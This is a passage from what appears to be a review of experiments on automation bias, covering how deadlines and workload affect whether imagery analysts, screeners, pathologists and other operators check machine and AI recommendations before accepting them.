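| 33% | 66% and 52% | 26% and 21% |

With the best aid, the analysts found more of the targets but also marked more distractors. With the worst, they marked fewer of both. The aid's quality affected how readily they called something a target, but had no measurable effect on their ability to tell targets from distractors. The worst aid did harm because analysts, who could have ignored the rectangles, missed targets that they would probably have marked without them.

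This suggests that a machine's output influences experts, too, in both directions. But it isn't evidence about deadlines, since the study reports neither a time limit nor how long the analysts looked. It also isn't clear evidence about checking, because an analyst may study every object closely and still be readier to say "target" after hearing that the software is usually right. If the extra distractors were mainly inside rectangles, that would point to commission errors, but the published figures combine objects with and without rectangles.

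The same group studied time limits separately in *The effects of time limitations on target identification* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2015). They showed 36 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force realistic aerial pictures of single military vehicles, with no machine aid. The picture disappeared after a set time, and the analyst chose from a list of six vehicles. In the first experiment, 18 analysts had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. In the second, the other 18 had three, four or five seconds.

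Analysts did as well with five seconds as with unlimited time. They also did as well with four seconds as with five, and slightly better on pictures of medium difficulty. With three seconds, they identified fewer vehicles at every level of difficulty. The results for the hardest pictures are somewhat inconsistent, since even a two-second limit did not reduce performance in the first experiment. Some inconsistency is to be expected with 18 people in each group.

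Checking a flagged vehicle against the raw image is similar to the task in the experiment, because the software has already done the searching and the analyst only has to identify what is in the box. If four seconds is enough for an expert, a thirty-second deadline is no reason to skip the check. The comparison is limited because the analysts in the experiment had only six possible answers, and no label had already suggested one of them. The experiment also doesn't apply to slower checks, such as going through an archive.

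### The time it takes to overrule a machine

People may take longer to look at an image after a machine has marked the wrong place on it. See and colleagues studied this at the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory, using real radar images of a Scud missile launcher and two other vehicles. Their 12 volunteers had no operational experience with radar, although nine had taken part in earlier studies with similar images. They looked for the launcher in 180 images with four boxes drawn by software, and in the same 180 images without boxes. They worked at their own pace but were told to be both quick and accurate, and the computer recorded how long they took.

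Overall, the boxes did not affect speed or accuracy, which was 79% with and without them, but they made people more confident. Results differed greatly between images. People found the launcher 88% of the time when the boxes covered all three vehicles, but 71% of the time when all four boxes were in the wrong place. In the latter case, correct answers took 8.3 seconds on average, compared with 5.5 without boxes. In the most cluttered terrain, correct answers took 14.5 seconds when the boxes were wrong and 8.6 when there were none.

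These slow answers came from people who found the launcher despite four wrong boxes. A ten-second limit would probably have prevented many of them, as the evidence-accumulation account predicts if wrong advice mainly slows correct judgements. This is only an inference, because nobody in the experiment had a deadline.

The harm from the wrong boxes may also be smaller than it seems. See and colleagues compared results for the images with wrong boxes with the average for all the images without boxes. The images in which the software missed every vehicle may have been harder for people too. If so, the volunteers would have been slower and less accurate on them even without boxes. The volunteers could switch the boxes off with a button, and their use of it might have shown when they chose to search for themselves, but the analysis covers only accuracy, speed and confidence.

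Other experiments also suggest that disagreeing with a machine, or even consulting it, takes time. McGuire and Bernkopf's participants were slower when they kept their own answer than when they adopted the AI's. In an experiment by Entin and Entin, described by See and colleagues, decisions took about 25% longer with an aid than without one, possibly because people had to request its supporting information. When time is short, they might skip that information and accept the recommendation.

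### Serving personnel and deadlines

*A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) reports the opinions of four crew members who had used target-recognition software aboard JSTARS, a US surveillance aircraft. All four found the software useful for locating missile launchers, and three wanted it to display a confidence level for each identification. A specialist also observed the crew on an 11-hour flight. The study did not compare the crew's work under different time limits or count how often they checked the software's identifications.

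More recently, in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues set out to test a military population under time limits. Participants played drone operators deciding whether to launch an attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without advice from an AI system. The researchers predicted that the shorter limit would increase over-reliance on the AI. The task is closer to a commander's or weapons operator's than to an analyst's, since an analyst has to identify what is in an image before anyone decides whether to attack.

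No published experiment appears to have given serving intelligence analysts machine outputs to assess, varied their deadline and recorded which evidence they opened. Such an experiment wouldn't require much new equipment, because the Israeli group already had radar images with rectangles of known reliability and a procedure for limiting viewing time. Researchers could combine the two and add a second image of each object that stays hidden until the analyst asks to see it.

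## Time-limit experiments in image inspection and AI-assisted decisions

Airport screeners, like imagery analysts, look for a few dangerous objects among many harmless ones, often with software that flags suspicious images. Rieger and Manzey (2020) simulated this work in two laboratory experiments. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and others had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid's advice appeared before participants inspected the image. In the second, they inspected the image, then saw the advice and made a final decision.

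The shorter limit made performance worse with or without an aid when the advice came first, but only for people working alone when it came second. Neither experiment reproduced the benefit that Rice, Keller and colleagues found in their drone task, where hurried people did better because they followed a good aid more. People with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid alone, so they weren't simply copying it, even with 4.5 seconds per image.

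### Sensitivity and response bias

A screener who misses more weapons under a deadline may have become worse at seeing them, or may want stronger evidence before stopping a bag. Researchers separate these possibilities with two scores from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty. *Sensitivity* measures how well someone tells bags with weapons from bags without them. *Response bias*, or the response criterion, measures how readily the person says "threat" when unsure.

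Suppose one screener stops 84% of the bags with weapons and 16% of the harmless ones, while another stops 93% and 31%. The formulas first convert each percentage into z, the number of standard deviations it lies from the middle of a bell curve. The first screener's percentages become 1 and −1, and the second's become about 1.5 and −0.5.

sensitivity = z(weapons stopped) − z(harmless bags stopped)

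criterion = −½ × [z(weapons stopped) + z(harmless bags stopped)]

Both screeners have a sensitivity of 2. The first has a criterion of 0 and the second −0.5, where a lower number means the screener is more ready to say "threat". The second screener catches more weapons but also stops more harmless bags.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, used both scores, with a slightly different formula for sensitivity. Their 45 participants, all novices, had either five or ten seconds per bag. Each person judged 240 bags, half with an aid and half without. The aid was right 85% of the time. In every 60 bags, 30 of which contained a gun or knife, it missed one weapon and wrongly flagged eight harmless bags.

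People with ten seconds judged 90.4% of the bags correctly, and people with five judged 83.7% correctly. Sensitivity was 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five. The criterion was −0.24 with ten seconds and −0.05 with five, so hurried people were also less ready to say "threat" and missed more weapons as a result. The aid lowered the criterion from −0.10 to −0.20, as expected from an aid that raises many false alarms.

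The aid did not change people's answers significantly more at five seconds than at ten on any measure, as it should have if time pressure had made them depend on it more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that this was because their time limits were milder than those in Rice's experiments, and because people had little reason to depend on an aid that slightly lowered their accuracy (86.3% with it, 88.3% without). The second reason fits the unhurried group better, because the aid's sensitivity on its own (2.59) was below that group's average but well above the hurried group's. Hurried people could have gained by following the aid more, but apparently they did not do so.

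The change in the criterion may partly reflect a rule of the experiment. If someone hadn't answered when time ran out, the program scored the bag as harmless, and participants knew this. One person in the five-second group always let the time run out instead of pressing the key for "no weapon". Some of that group's "no weapon" answers may therefore have been unfinished searches.

### How much of an image people uncover

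In the same experiment, the program showed the whole bag for a fifth of a second, then covered it in grey. Participants moved a small window with the mouse to see parts of it. To measure how much evidence they looked at, the experiment recorded the share of the screen they had uncovered before they answered.

People uncovered an average of 27% of the screen when a bag contained a weapon, because they could stop once they found it, and 47% when it didn't. Under the tighter time limit, they uncovered less of the bags without weapons, even though they moved the window faster. They also uncovered less of these bags when they had the aid. The aid reduced searching by about the same amount under either limit, so time pressure and the aid don't seem to have strengthened each other's effects.

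When people correctly judged a bag harmless before the deadline, they took about 4 seconds under the 5-second limit and about 6.5 seconds under the 10-second limit, so they stopped searching with time left. This fits the assumption in evidence-accumulation models that people in a hurry settle for less evidence, but these times exclude the bags on which people ran out of time.

The experiment also suggests that people searching in a hurry are more likely to miss threats in unusual places. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds to search, people were equally accurate wherever the weapon was, but with five they were about 5 percentage points more accurate when it was in the usual quarter. An imagery analyst who searched this way would be most likely to miss a launcher in an unusual place, which would be an omission error if the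 software had missed it too.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used the same method of uncovering an image. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure varied from image to image in one experiment and between blocks of images in the other. In both, it lowered sensitivity among people working alone but not among those with the aid.

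Participants searched less under time pressure and also searched less when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking its recommendations. This is some of the most direct evidence that people under a deadline look at less before they answer. But people also search less when hurried without an aid, so the aid doesn't explain all of the drop under pressure. Participants' sensitivity with the aid was always below the aid's own, so they didn't follow it completely. Because the aid was so reliable, overruling it hurt their performance more than checking it too little could have.

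### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests only work above a certain share. They usually estimate by eye and fairly quickly, and their estimates often differ. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who do this work. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience.

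Each person first estimated the share for 20 images without help. After a two-week break, they did the same for those images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was a real one that was highly accurate on about half the images and made some large errors on the others. In each session, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The picture blurred after three-quarters of that time, but people could still answer after the countdown ended.

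The researchers treated a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. Across both conditions, the advice also corrected 29 wrong judgements.

The 7% is a share of all 280 estimates, not of the times the AI gave wrong advice. In many of the 280, the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate at which bad advice overturned a correct judgement must have been higher among the cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

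The study also measured how far each estimate moved towards the advice, whether or not it crossed 25%. The score is the distance between a person's first and final estimates, divided by that distance plus the distance remaining to the AI's estimate. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the pathologist's final estimate is 40%, the score is 20 ÷ (20 + 20), or 0.5. Someone who adopts the AI's estimate scores 1, and someone who doesn't move scores 0.

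The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. Rosbach and colleagues found this difference statistically significant (t = 2.80 with 27 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports the same finding from the same experiment, but gives p = 0.005 because it uses a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction.

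The two measures are compatible. A pathologist who would have said 50% alone and says 60% after seeing the AI's 70% has moved halfway towards the advice but stays above the 25% line. Advice could similarly change an intelligence analyst's estimate of how many vehicles are in a depot without changing the decision based on it.

However, the alignment score counts moves away from the advice as well as moves towards it. If someone estimates 40% alone, the AI estimates 50% and the person's final answer is 30%, the score is 10 ÷ (20 + 10), or 0.33, even though the person moved away from the AI's estimate. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one session to the next, which would raise the score even if nobody looked at the advice. A group that made both sets of estimates without AI would have shown how much of the 0.06 difference came from this variation.

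Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made the overturned judgements worse. In these cases, the final estimates were 19.4 percentage points from the truth on average without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance. Each group had only 19 cases, and the errors within it varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

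The second paper looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's existing views. It focused on cases where the expert and the AI had both erred in the same direction. Experts generally stayed closer to the AI's estimate when it was already close to their own. Each extra percentage point between the two estimates left the final answer about 0.65 points further from the AI's estimate without the countdown, and 0.56 points further with it.

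So hurried experts may have been slightly less selective about which advice they followed. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias could displace confirmation bias when time is short, but they did not test the difference between the two figures. The experts' confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If analysts are similar, they may not be able to tell from their confidence that a deadline has affected their work.

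### Advice before or after a first answer

The clearest rise in over-reliance comes from an experiment with logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked online workers in the United States to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules for deciding which medicine would treat them. One medicine was best, another was acceptable, and the rest were wrong.

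An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a merely acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short reason. Some participants saw this advice with the puzzle, some saw it after giving a first answer, some received a random mixture, and some had no AI. Those under time pressure saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, a recommended limit that they could go over.

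In the first experiment, 159 people each worked some periods with timers and some without. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. But people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed, so the periods without timers were no longer a fair comparison. In a second experiment, 316 new participants worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none.

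| Second experiment | Time per puzzle, without and with timers | Accuracy score, without and with timers | Over-reliance, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 and 44 seconds | 0.66 and 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76 and 41 seconds | 0.77 and 0.74 | 41% and 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 and 55 seconds | 0.79 and 0.76 | 36% and 44% |

The accuracy score gives half a point for an acceptable medicine. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted. The rise from 41% to 59% was significant, while the rise from 36% to 44% was described only as marginal. But in the group with a random mixture of formats, over-reliance was slightly lower with timers (44%) than without them (50%).

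Half of the recommendations in this measure were acceptable medicines, meaning they would work but a better one was available. Swaroop and colleagues included them because people could easily confirm that they would work without finding the better one. A participant who checked the recommendation against the rules, found that it worked and moved on would therefore still count as over-reliant. Some of the increase may reflect hurried people settling for a good enough answer rather than accepting the AI's answer without checking it.

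That could be a sensible choice. At the experiment's average speeds, a hurried person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice first and 22 with advice second. Multiplying by the accuracy scores gives roughly 22 points against 17. But the person with advice first would also adopt about seven wrong or second-best recommendations, compared with about four. The better arrangement depends on how much damage those extra mistakes do.

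Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into those who over-relied on the AI more and those who over-relied less. Participants' behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half, with or without timers. Only those who over-relied less did better than both the AI and people working alone. Personality measures were at best weakly related to over-reliance.

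The order of advice seemed to matter most for people in the more reliant group. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. Getting the advice second also made them slower. The less reliant group was about as accurate either way. This comparison was exploratory and used only the participants who saw a mixture of formats.

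### Time to look and time to revise

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had to give a first answer and the time they had to revise it after seeing an AI's advice. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, and the effect depended on the task. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on it less. People also tended to keep their first answers.

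This fits the argument that hurried people may skip advice because it takes time to consider, especially once they have their own answer. But relying less on advice doesn't mean checking it more. Someone who ignores a recommendation because only two seconds are left has rejected it without checking, just as another person might accept it without checking.

A more recent experiment limited only viewing time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

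The advice raised accuracy from 65% to 79% on average and helped most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for ten. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the advice under time pressure, though they note that people who make more mistakes also have more reason to change their answers.

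The reported averages suggest that this accounts for most of the difference. First answers were wrong for about 37% of pairs after two seconds and 32% after ten, so hurried people disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. At both limits, people switched to the system's answer in a little under half of these disagreements, so time pressure does not seem to have made them much more willing to defer to it.

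When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the number of correct answers participants gave by 44% after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the system gave only two wrong answers at each limit, far too few to rule out an effect of time pressure. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier set of faces showed a similar pattern, which was also not significant.

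Participants in this experiment could no longer see the faces when they got the system's advice, so they could compare it only with their memory and their confidence. They changed about 30% of the answers they had called a guess and 7% of those they had called definite. These rates were nearly the same whether the system was right or wrong, which suggests that participants could use their confidence to judge when they might need help but not to recognize bad advice.

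This restriction is unusual for an analyst, who can normally reopen an image. But it resembles a briefing in which an officer sees a picture for a few seconds and is later told the software's output.

Participants in the military experiment by Salatino and colleagues received the AI's advice at a similar point, after reviewing a scenario but before deciding whether to attack. The 36 participants were cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of those involving a moral conflict. Neither the four-second limit nor the AI's advice had a reported effect on these percentages.

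The researchers did not report how often people followed wrong advice, so the results don't test their prediction about over-reliance. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with the AI than without it, and slightly less responsible with four seconds than with fifteen. A person who feels less responsible might see less reason to check, but the experiment did not measure checking.

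Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) that did measure how well people caught errors. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Together with the puzzle experiment, this result supports the view that tight deadlines can increase commission errors. It doesn't show whether people looked at less of the evidence or looked at it less effectively.

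### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Set-up | Effect of the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds; advice before or after inspection | Worse results when advice came first, but not when it came second |
| Rieger and Manzey, medical search | Simulated images; highly reliable aid | Less searching; no loss of sensitivity with the aid |
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | 45 novices; 5 or 10 seconds; advice first | Less searching of harmless bags; no greater dependence on the aid |
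| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | 28 pathology experts; ten-second countdown or none | Estimates moved further towards advice; no more overturned judgements |
| Swaroop and colleagues, puzzles | 316 online workers; timers or none | More over-reliance when advice came first; a smaller, marginal rise when it came second |
| Cao and colleagues | Separate limits on looking and revising | No consistent effect of less looking; usually less reliance with less time to revise |
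| Hua and colleagues, faces | 129 online participants; 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | More changes of answer; no significant rise in accepted errors |

Some of the disagreement may come from whether people answer before they see the advice. When advice appears with the image, accepting it is the quickest option, so time pressure should increase reliance on it. If people have already answered for themselves, pressure on the time to revise should reduce reliance, because it is quicker to keep their own answer. The puzzle results and those of Cao and colleagues both fit this pattern.

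Anchoring could produce the same result. According to this account, people start from the first figure they see and adjust away from it as they think, so they stop too early if time runs out. A pathologist who doubts an AI estimate of 61% might lower it to 40% with enough time, but only to 50% before the picture blurs. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which more time helped people move away from an AI's recommendation and towards their own knowledge.

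The experts in the pathology experiment first made estimates unaided, but in a second session two weeks later, the AI's figure appeared beside the image from the start. The experiment therefore belongs with the studies that show advice first. Seeing the advice first may help explain why the experts' estimates moved further towards it under time pressure.

Whether advice comes before or after a person's initial decision may matter little unless they are in a hurry. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), people reading X-rays saw an AI's findings either with the image or after making an initial diagnosis. They spent about the same time either way, according to Swaroop and colleagues' summary. In the puzzle experiment, the two formats also took nearly the same time without timers, but with timers people were 14 seconds faster when the advice came first. They apparently used the early advice as a shortcut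 only when pressed for time.

The luggage experiments fit less well. Hurried screeners who saw the advice first should have followed the highly reliable aid and been protected from the short time limit, but only those who saw the advice second were protected. This may be because screeners who have already inspected the bag know how unsure they are and can use the advice where they need it. Participants in the face-matching experiment did this, changing far more of their guesses than of their confident answers. Screeners who see the advice first must decide how far to trust it before they know whether they will get a good look at the bag.

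The difference between the machine's ability and the person's also matters, because a deadline can change it. In the puzzle experiment, the AI had an accuracy score of 0.70. People working alone scored almost as high without timers, at 0.66, but only 0.51 with timers. In the face-matching experiment, the system was far better than people at every time limit, and the shorter viewing time lowered people's unaided accuracy by only about 5 points. With the countdown, the average error in pathologists' unaided estimates rose only slightly, from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points.

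Reliance rose most in the puzzle experiment, where the deadline hurt unaided performance most, and only a little in the other two. Three experiments with different measures can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense if people follow a machine more when they can do less without it. If so, the same deadline could affect two analysts differently. One who can recognise a launcher in four seconds loses little from a ten-second limit, while a less experienced colleague may have only the machine's label to go on.

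The luggage experiment with the 85% reliable aid is an exception, because haste clearly made people worse at the task and they still didn't rely more on the aid. They may not have realised that the aid had become better than they were. The program showed them their own accuracy after each block of 60 bags, but never the aid's. The aid's errors were also mostly false alarms, which people could sometimes discover by searching the bag and finding nothing. People may lose trust faster in an aid that often raises false alarms than in one that silently misses things.

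How hard a task is without help probably also affects how easily people can check the advice. In the puzzles, the AI gave a short reason that pointed to a symptom people could look up in the rules. In the X-rays, the aid indicated whether a bag contained a weapon but not where it was, so checking a warning took as long as searching without one. A box around the suspicious object would have made warnings much quicker to check, but it would not have helped with bags the aid had cleared, because confirming that a bag contains no weapon requires searching all of it.

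These deadlines were also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally face a large number of specimens, not a countdown for each one. They can spend longer on a difficult slide and make up the time on easy ones. An analyst with a queue can do the same, so experiments with a fixed limit may exaggerate how much time pressure harms the checking of difficult cases. They may also understate the harm to easy-looking cases, which an analyst could hurry through to save time.

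Current AI systems make over-reliance harder to study, because their errors on such tasks can be rare. Hua and colleagues used a real face-recognition network that judged all 78 of their pairs correctly, so they had to reverse six of its answers to create errors for participants to catch. This lowered its accuracy to 92.3%. At that rate, giving each person ten errors at each time limit would take about 130 pairs per limit. At 99% accuracy, it would take 1,000. An experimenter could plant more errors in fewer trials, but participants might then notice that the system was unreliable and check it more than they would at work.

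## Experiments on workload and competing tasks

Most of the time-limit experiments gave people one item at a time and asked for a decision. An analyst on watch usually has several jobs at once, and some machine errors never prompt her to make a decision. If software misses a launcher in a video feed, nothing on her screen changes, and she will notice the miss only if she happens to be watching that feed. Researchers have studied this situation mainly with flight and air-traffic simulations, where a person does some tasks by hand while supervising a machine that does another.

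### Monitoring alone and alongside other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation, over four 30-minute sessions. In one condition, participants steered a symbol onto a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. In the other, they only supervised the automated gauges. The automation missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch.

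The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes of doing all three tasks, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than the others. When people had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or switching.

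*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), reports that people caught over 70% of malfunctions when they did all three tasks by hand, and substantially fewer when the automation took over the gauges. So detection suffered when people had other work and also had a machine that seemed to be watching the gauges for them. Neither the other work nor the automation alone stopped people from watching the gauges.

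*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected 14 of them when its reliability was high and nine when it was low. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted from its usual position. After the fourth block, participants whose automation kept changing in reliability caught more than 80% of the failures, while detection stayed low among those whose automation had constant reliability.

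Among people with constant automation, it made no significant difference whether the machine missed two malfunctions per block or seven. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people weigh the value of checking, because checking the gauges was worth much more when the machine missed seven. But each subgroup had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

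"Complacency" may not fully describe why participants neglected the gauges, because they may have been partly following instructions. The researchers told them to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also told them that the automation wasn't fully reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. An analyst gets much the same mixed message if her supervisor asks her to concentrate on writing a report because software is monitoring the feed, and then holds her responsible for what the software misses.

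Neglecting the gauges did not necessarily make the overall result worse. Automation that catches 14 of 16 malfunctions handles 87.5% of them even if the person catches none, which is better than people managed by hand. With the less reliable automation, a person who caught nothing would leave the total at 56%, so neglect would be harmful. It would also be harmful if the more reliable automation stopped working, which the researchers simulated by switching the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant automation began to catch more malfunctions, but they never caught up with the other group. This fits the suggestion that not checking can become a habit.

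In another experiment in the same report, a different group of 24 adults did the three tasks by hand, then with one of them automated, then by hand again. Automating the steering or the fuel task made people faster at spotting malfunctions on the gauges, which they were still monitoring themselves. So taking a task away can improve monitoring, although the benefit faded with practice.

### Later tests of the effect

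Automation that misses one malfunction in eight is unreliable by aviation standards. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) used more reliable automation. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching an automated display for failures. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, reports that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. With highly reliable systems, people got worse at monitoring as they gained experience. In the second study, the automation failed once in three sessions. One failure is weak evidence about any individual, but it is closer to what operators of good equipment face.

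Bailey varied how demanding the monitoring was, not how many other tasks people had. Performance was poorer on the more demanding displays and kept falling as people gained experience. Both main accounts of checking predict this, because a demanding display takes more attention and makes each check take more effort. A complicated display may also be harder to read.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports a larger experiment, in which 96 participants supervised several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time, once under low workload and once under high. Participants were worse at detecting the automation's failures when workload was high. They also failed to notice its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a miss, a false alarm directs the person's attention to a particular spot, where they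 can see that nothing is wrong.

Eye tracking in the same experiment showed that participants divided their attention roughly equally among the displays, even though one failed six times as often as another. Detection also hardly varied with reliability. Dividing attention equally is wasteful for an analyst who can check only a fixed number of outputs. If three pieces of software make 30, 15 and 5 errors per hundred outputs, and every output takes equally long to check, she should check the first one's outputs before any others.

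The most direct evidence that competing work makes people look at an automated task less often comes from a 2018 eye-tracking experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues. Participants steered by hand while automation helped them monitor a set of gauges. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) reports that when the steering was harder, participants looked at the monitoring task less often and said they trusted the automation less. This fits the argument by Merritt and colleagues that people can neglect a machine they don't much trust.

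In later experiments with similar simulations, the effect of workload on trust varied. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) found that trust in automation increased when people multitasked under high workload in scenarios involving risk. *Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking* (2024) found that more frequent interruptions changed people's response times but not their trust in the automation. Bailey found that people who trusted the system more monitored it less well.

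Most of these participants were not professionals, but at least one experiment tested air traffic controllers. Gouraud and colleagues describe work by Willems and Truitt in which controllers passively monitored traffic instead of controlling it. They were slower to answer questions about the traffic, and they recalled less of it as the number of aircraft rose. The experiment measured what the controllers had taken in, not what they looked at, but it suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem.

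### Using automation that people distrust

*The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection* (Biros, Daly and Gunsch, 2004) examines the case in which an analyst has a specific reason to doubt her software, such as a warning that an adversary has tampered with it. The paper appears to be based on an experiment that Daly describes in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. Biros supervised the thesis and Gunsch sat on its committee.

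The 40 participants were officers studying at the institute, from second lieutenant to major, and officer cadets from a nearby university. They played weapons directors aboard an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and coordinates other aircraft. Their job was to send friendly aircraft against enemy ones around Malta and, when they could spare the resources, to attack enemy bases. Their only experience of the role was about an hour of training.

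Software recommended which aircraft to send where. A participant could accept a recommendation with one click, or accept all current ones at once from a menu. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and careful positioning with the mouse.

Daly divided the participants into four groups of ten. Half read a briefing that described an information-warfare attack on the system. It said that the attack seemed to have targeted the system's recommendations and that tests showed their effectiveness and reliability had dropped by about 15%. The other half read a similar briefing that didn't mention an attack. Within each half, one group had to deal with about 2.5 times as many friendly and enemy forces as the other. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the software from 1 to 6.

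| Group | Average trust | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, low load | 4.7 | 82% |
| No warning, high load | 4.9 | 84% |
| Warning, low load | 3.5 | 42% |
| Warning, high load | 3.4 | 62% |

People kept using automation they distrusted, and they used it more when they were busy. The two groups that received the warning had about equally low trust in the software, but the busy group accepted 62% of its recommendations and the less busy group 42%, a difference Daly found statistically significant. Among people who received no warning, workload made almost no difference, perhaps because they were already accepting most of the recommendations.

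Daly concludes that load weakens the link between trust and use. That requires the 20-point gap between the warned groups to be reliably larger than the 2-point gap between the unwarned ones, but Daly compared the groups in pairs and didn't test this directly. A test based on the published averages and their spread gives t ≈ 1.98 with 36 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.055), just short of the usual significance threshold. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on data from ten people per group.

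The busy group may also have been right to accept more recommendations, judging by the formula for the value of a check. Directing aircraft by hand was slow, and this group had 2.5 times as many to direct, so a mediocre recommendation may have been much better than leaving an aircraft idle. The system was also still right most of the time after its reliability fell by 15%.

The experiment Daly describes couldn't measure whether anyone detected deceptive data, despite the title of the 2004 article, because there wasn't any. Daly had hoped to alter information during the simulation, but the computers weren't powerful enough, so the briefing described an attack that never happened. The recommendations were equally good for the warned groups and the others. The less busy group accepted only 42% of them and so rejected a lot of sound advice. The busy group's higher acceptance rate was arguably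 closer to what the quality of the recommendations justified. The experiment also didn't record whether people examined a recommendation before accepting it.

In an experiment by Fields (2001), which Daly summarises, participants in a similar command simulation could contact a separate source to verify information that they suspected an enemy had manipulated. Some said afterwards that they had been too busy with the main task to do so, or had forgotten that they could. More time would help the first group, while the second needed a reminder. However, these were recollections, and people who hadn't bothered to check might well have given the same explanations.

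### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera recorded verification by 120 students in the final two years of a medical degree as they prescribed drugs for fictional patients using simulated prescribing software. In some scenarios the software gave correct safety alerts. In others it failed to warn about a dangerous prescription or raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest it gave no alerts at all. Some scenarios were simple and others complex.

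Students could open a drug reference to check whether a prescription was safe. The reference was independent of the alerts, so opening it counts as verification, even if some students didn't read it properly.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that, in both simple and complex scenarios, fewer students opened the relevant reference when they had incorrect alerts than when they had no alerts. Students who didn't open it missed more of the dangerous prescriptions that the software had failed to flag and acted on more of its false alarms.

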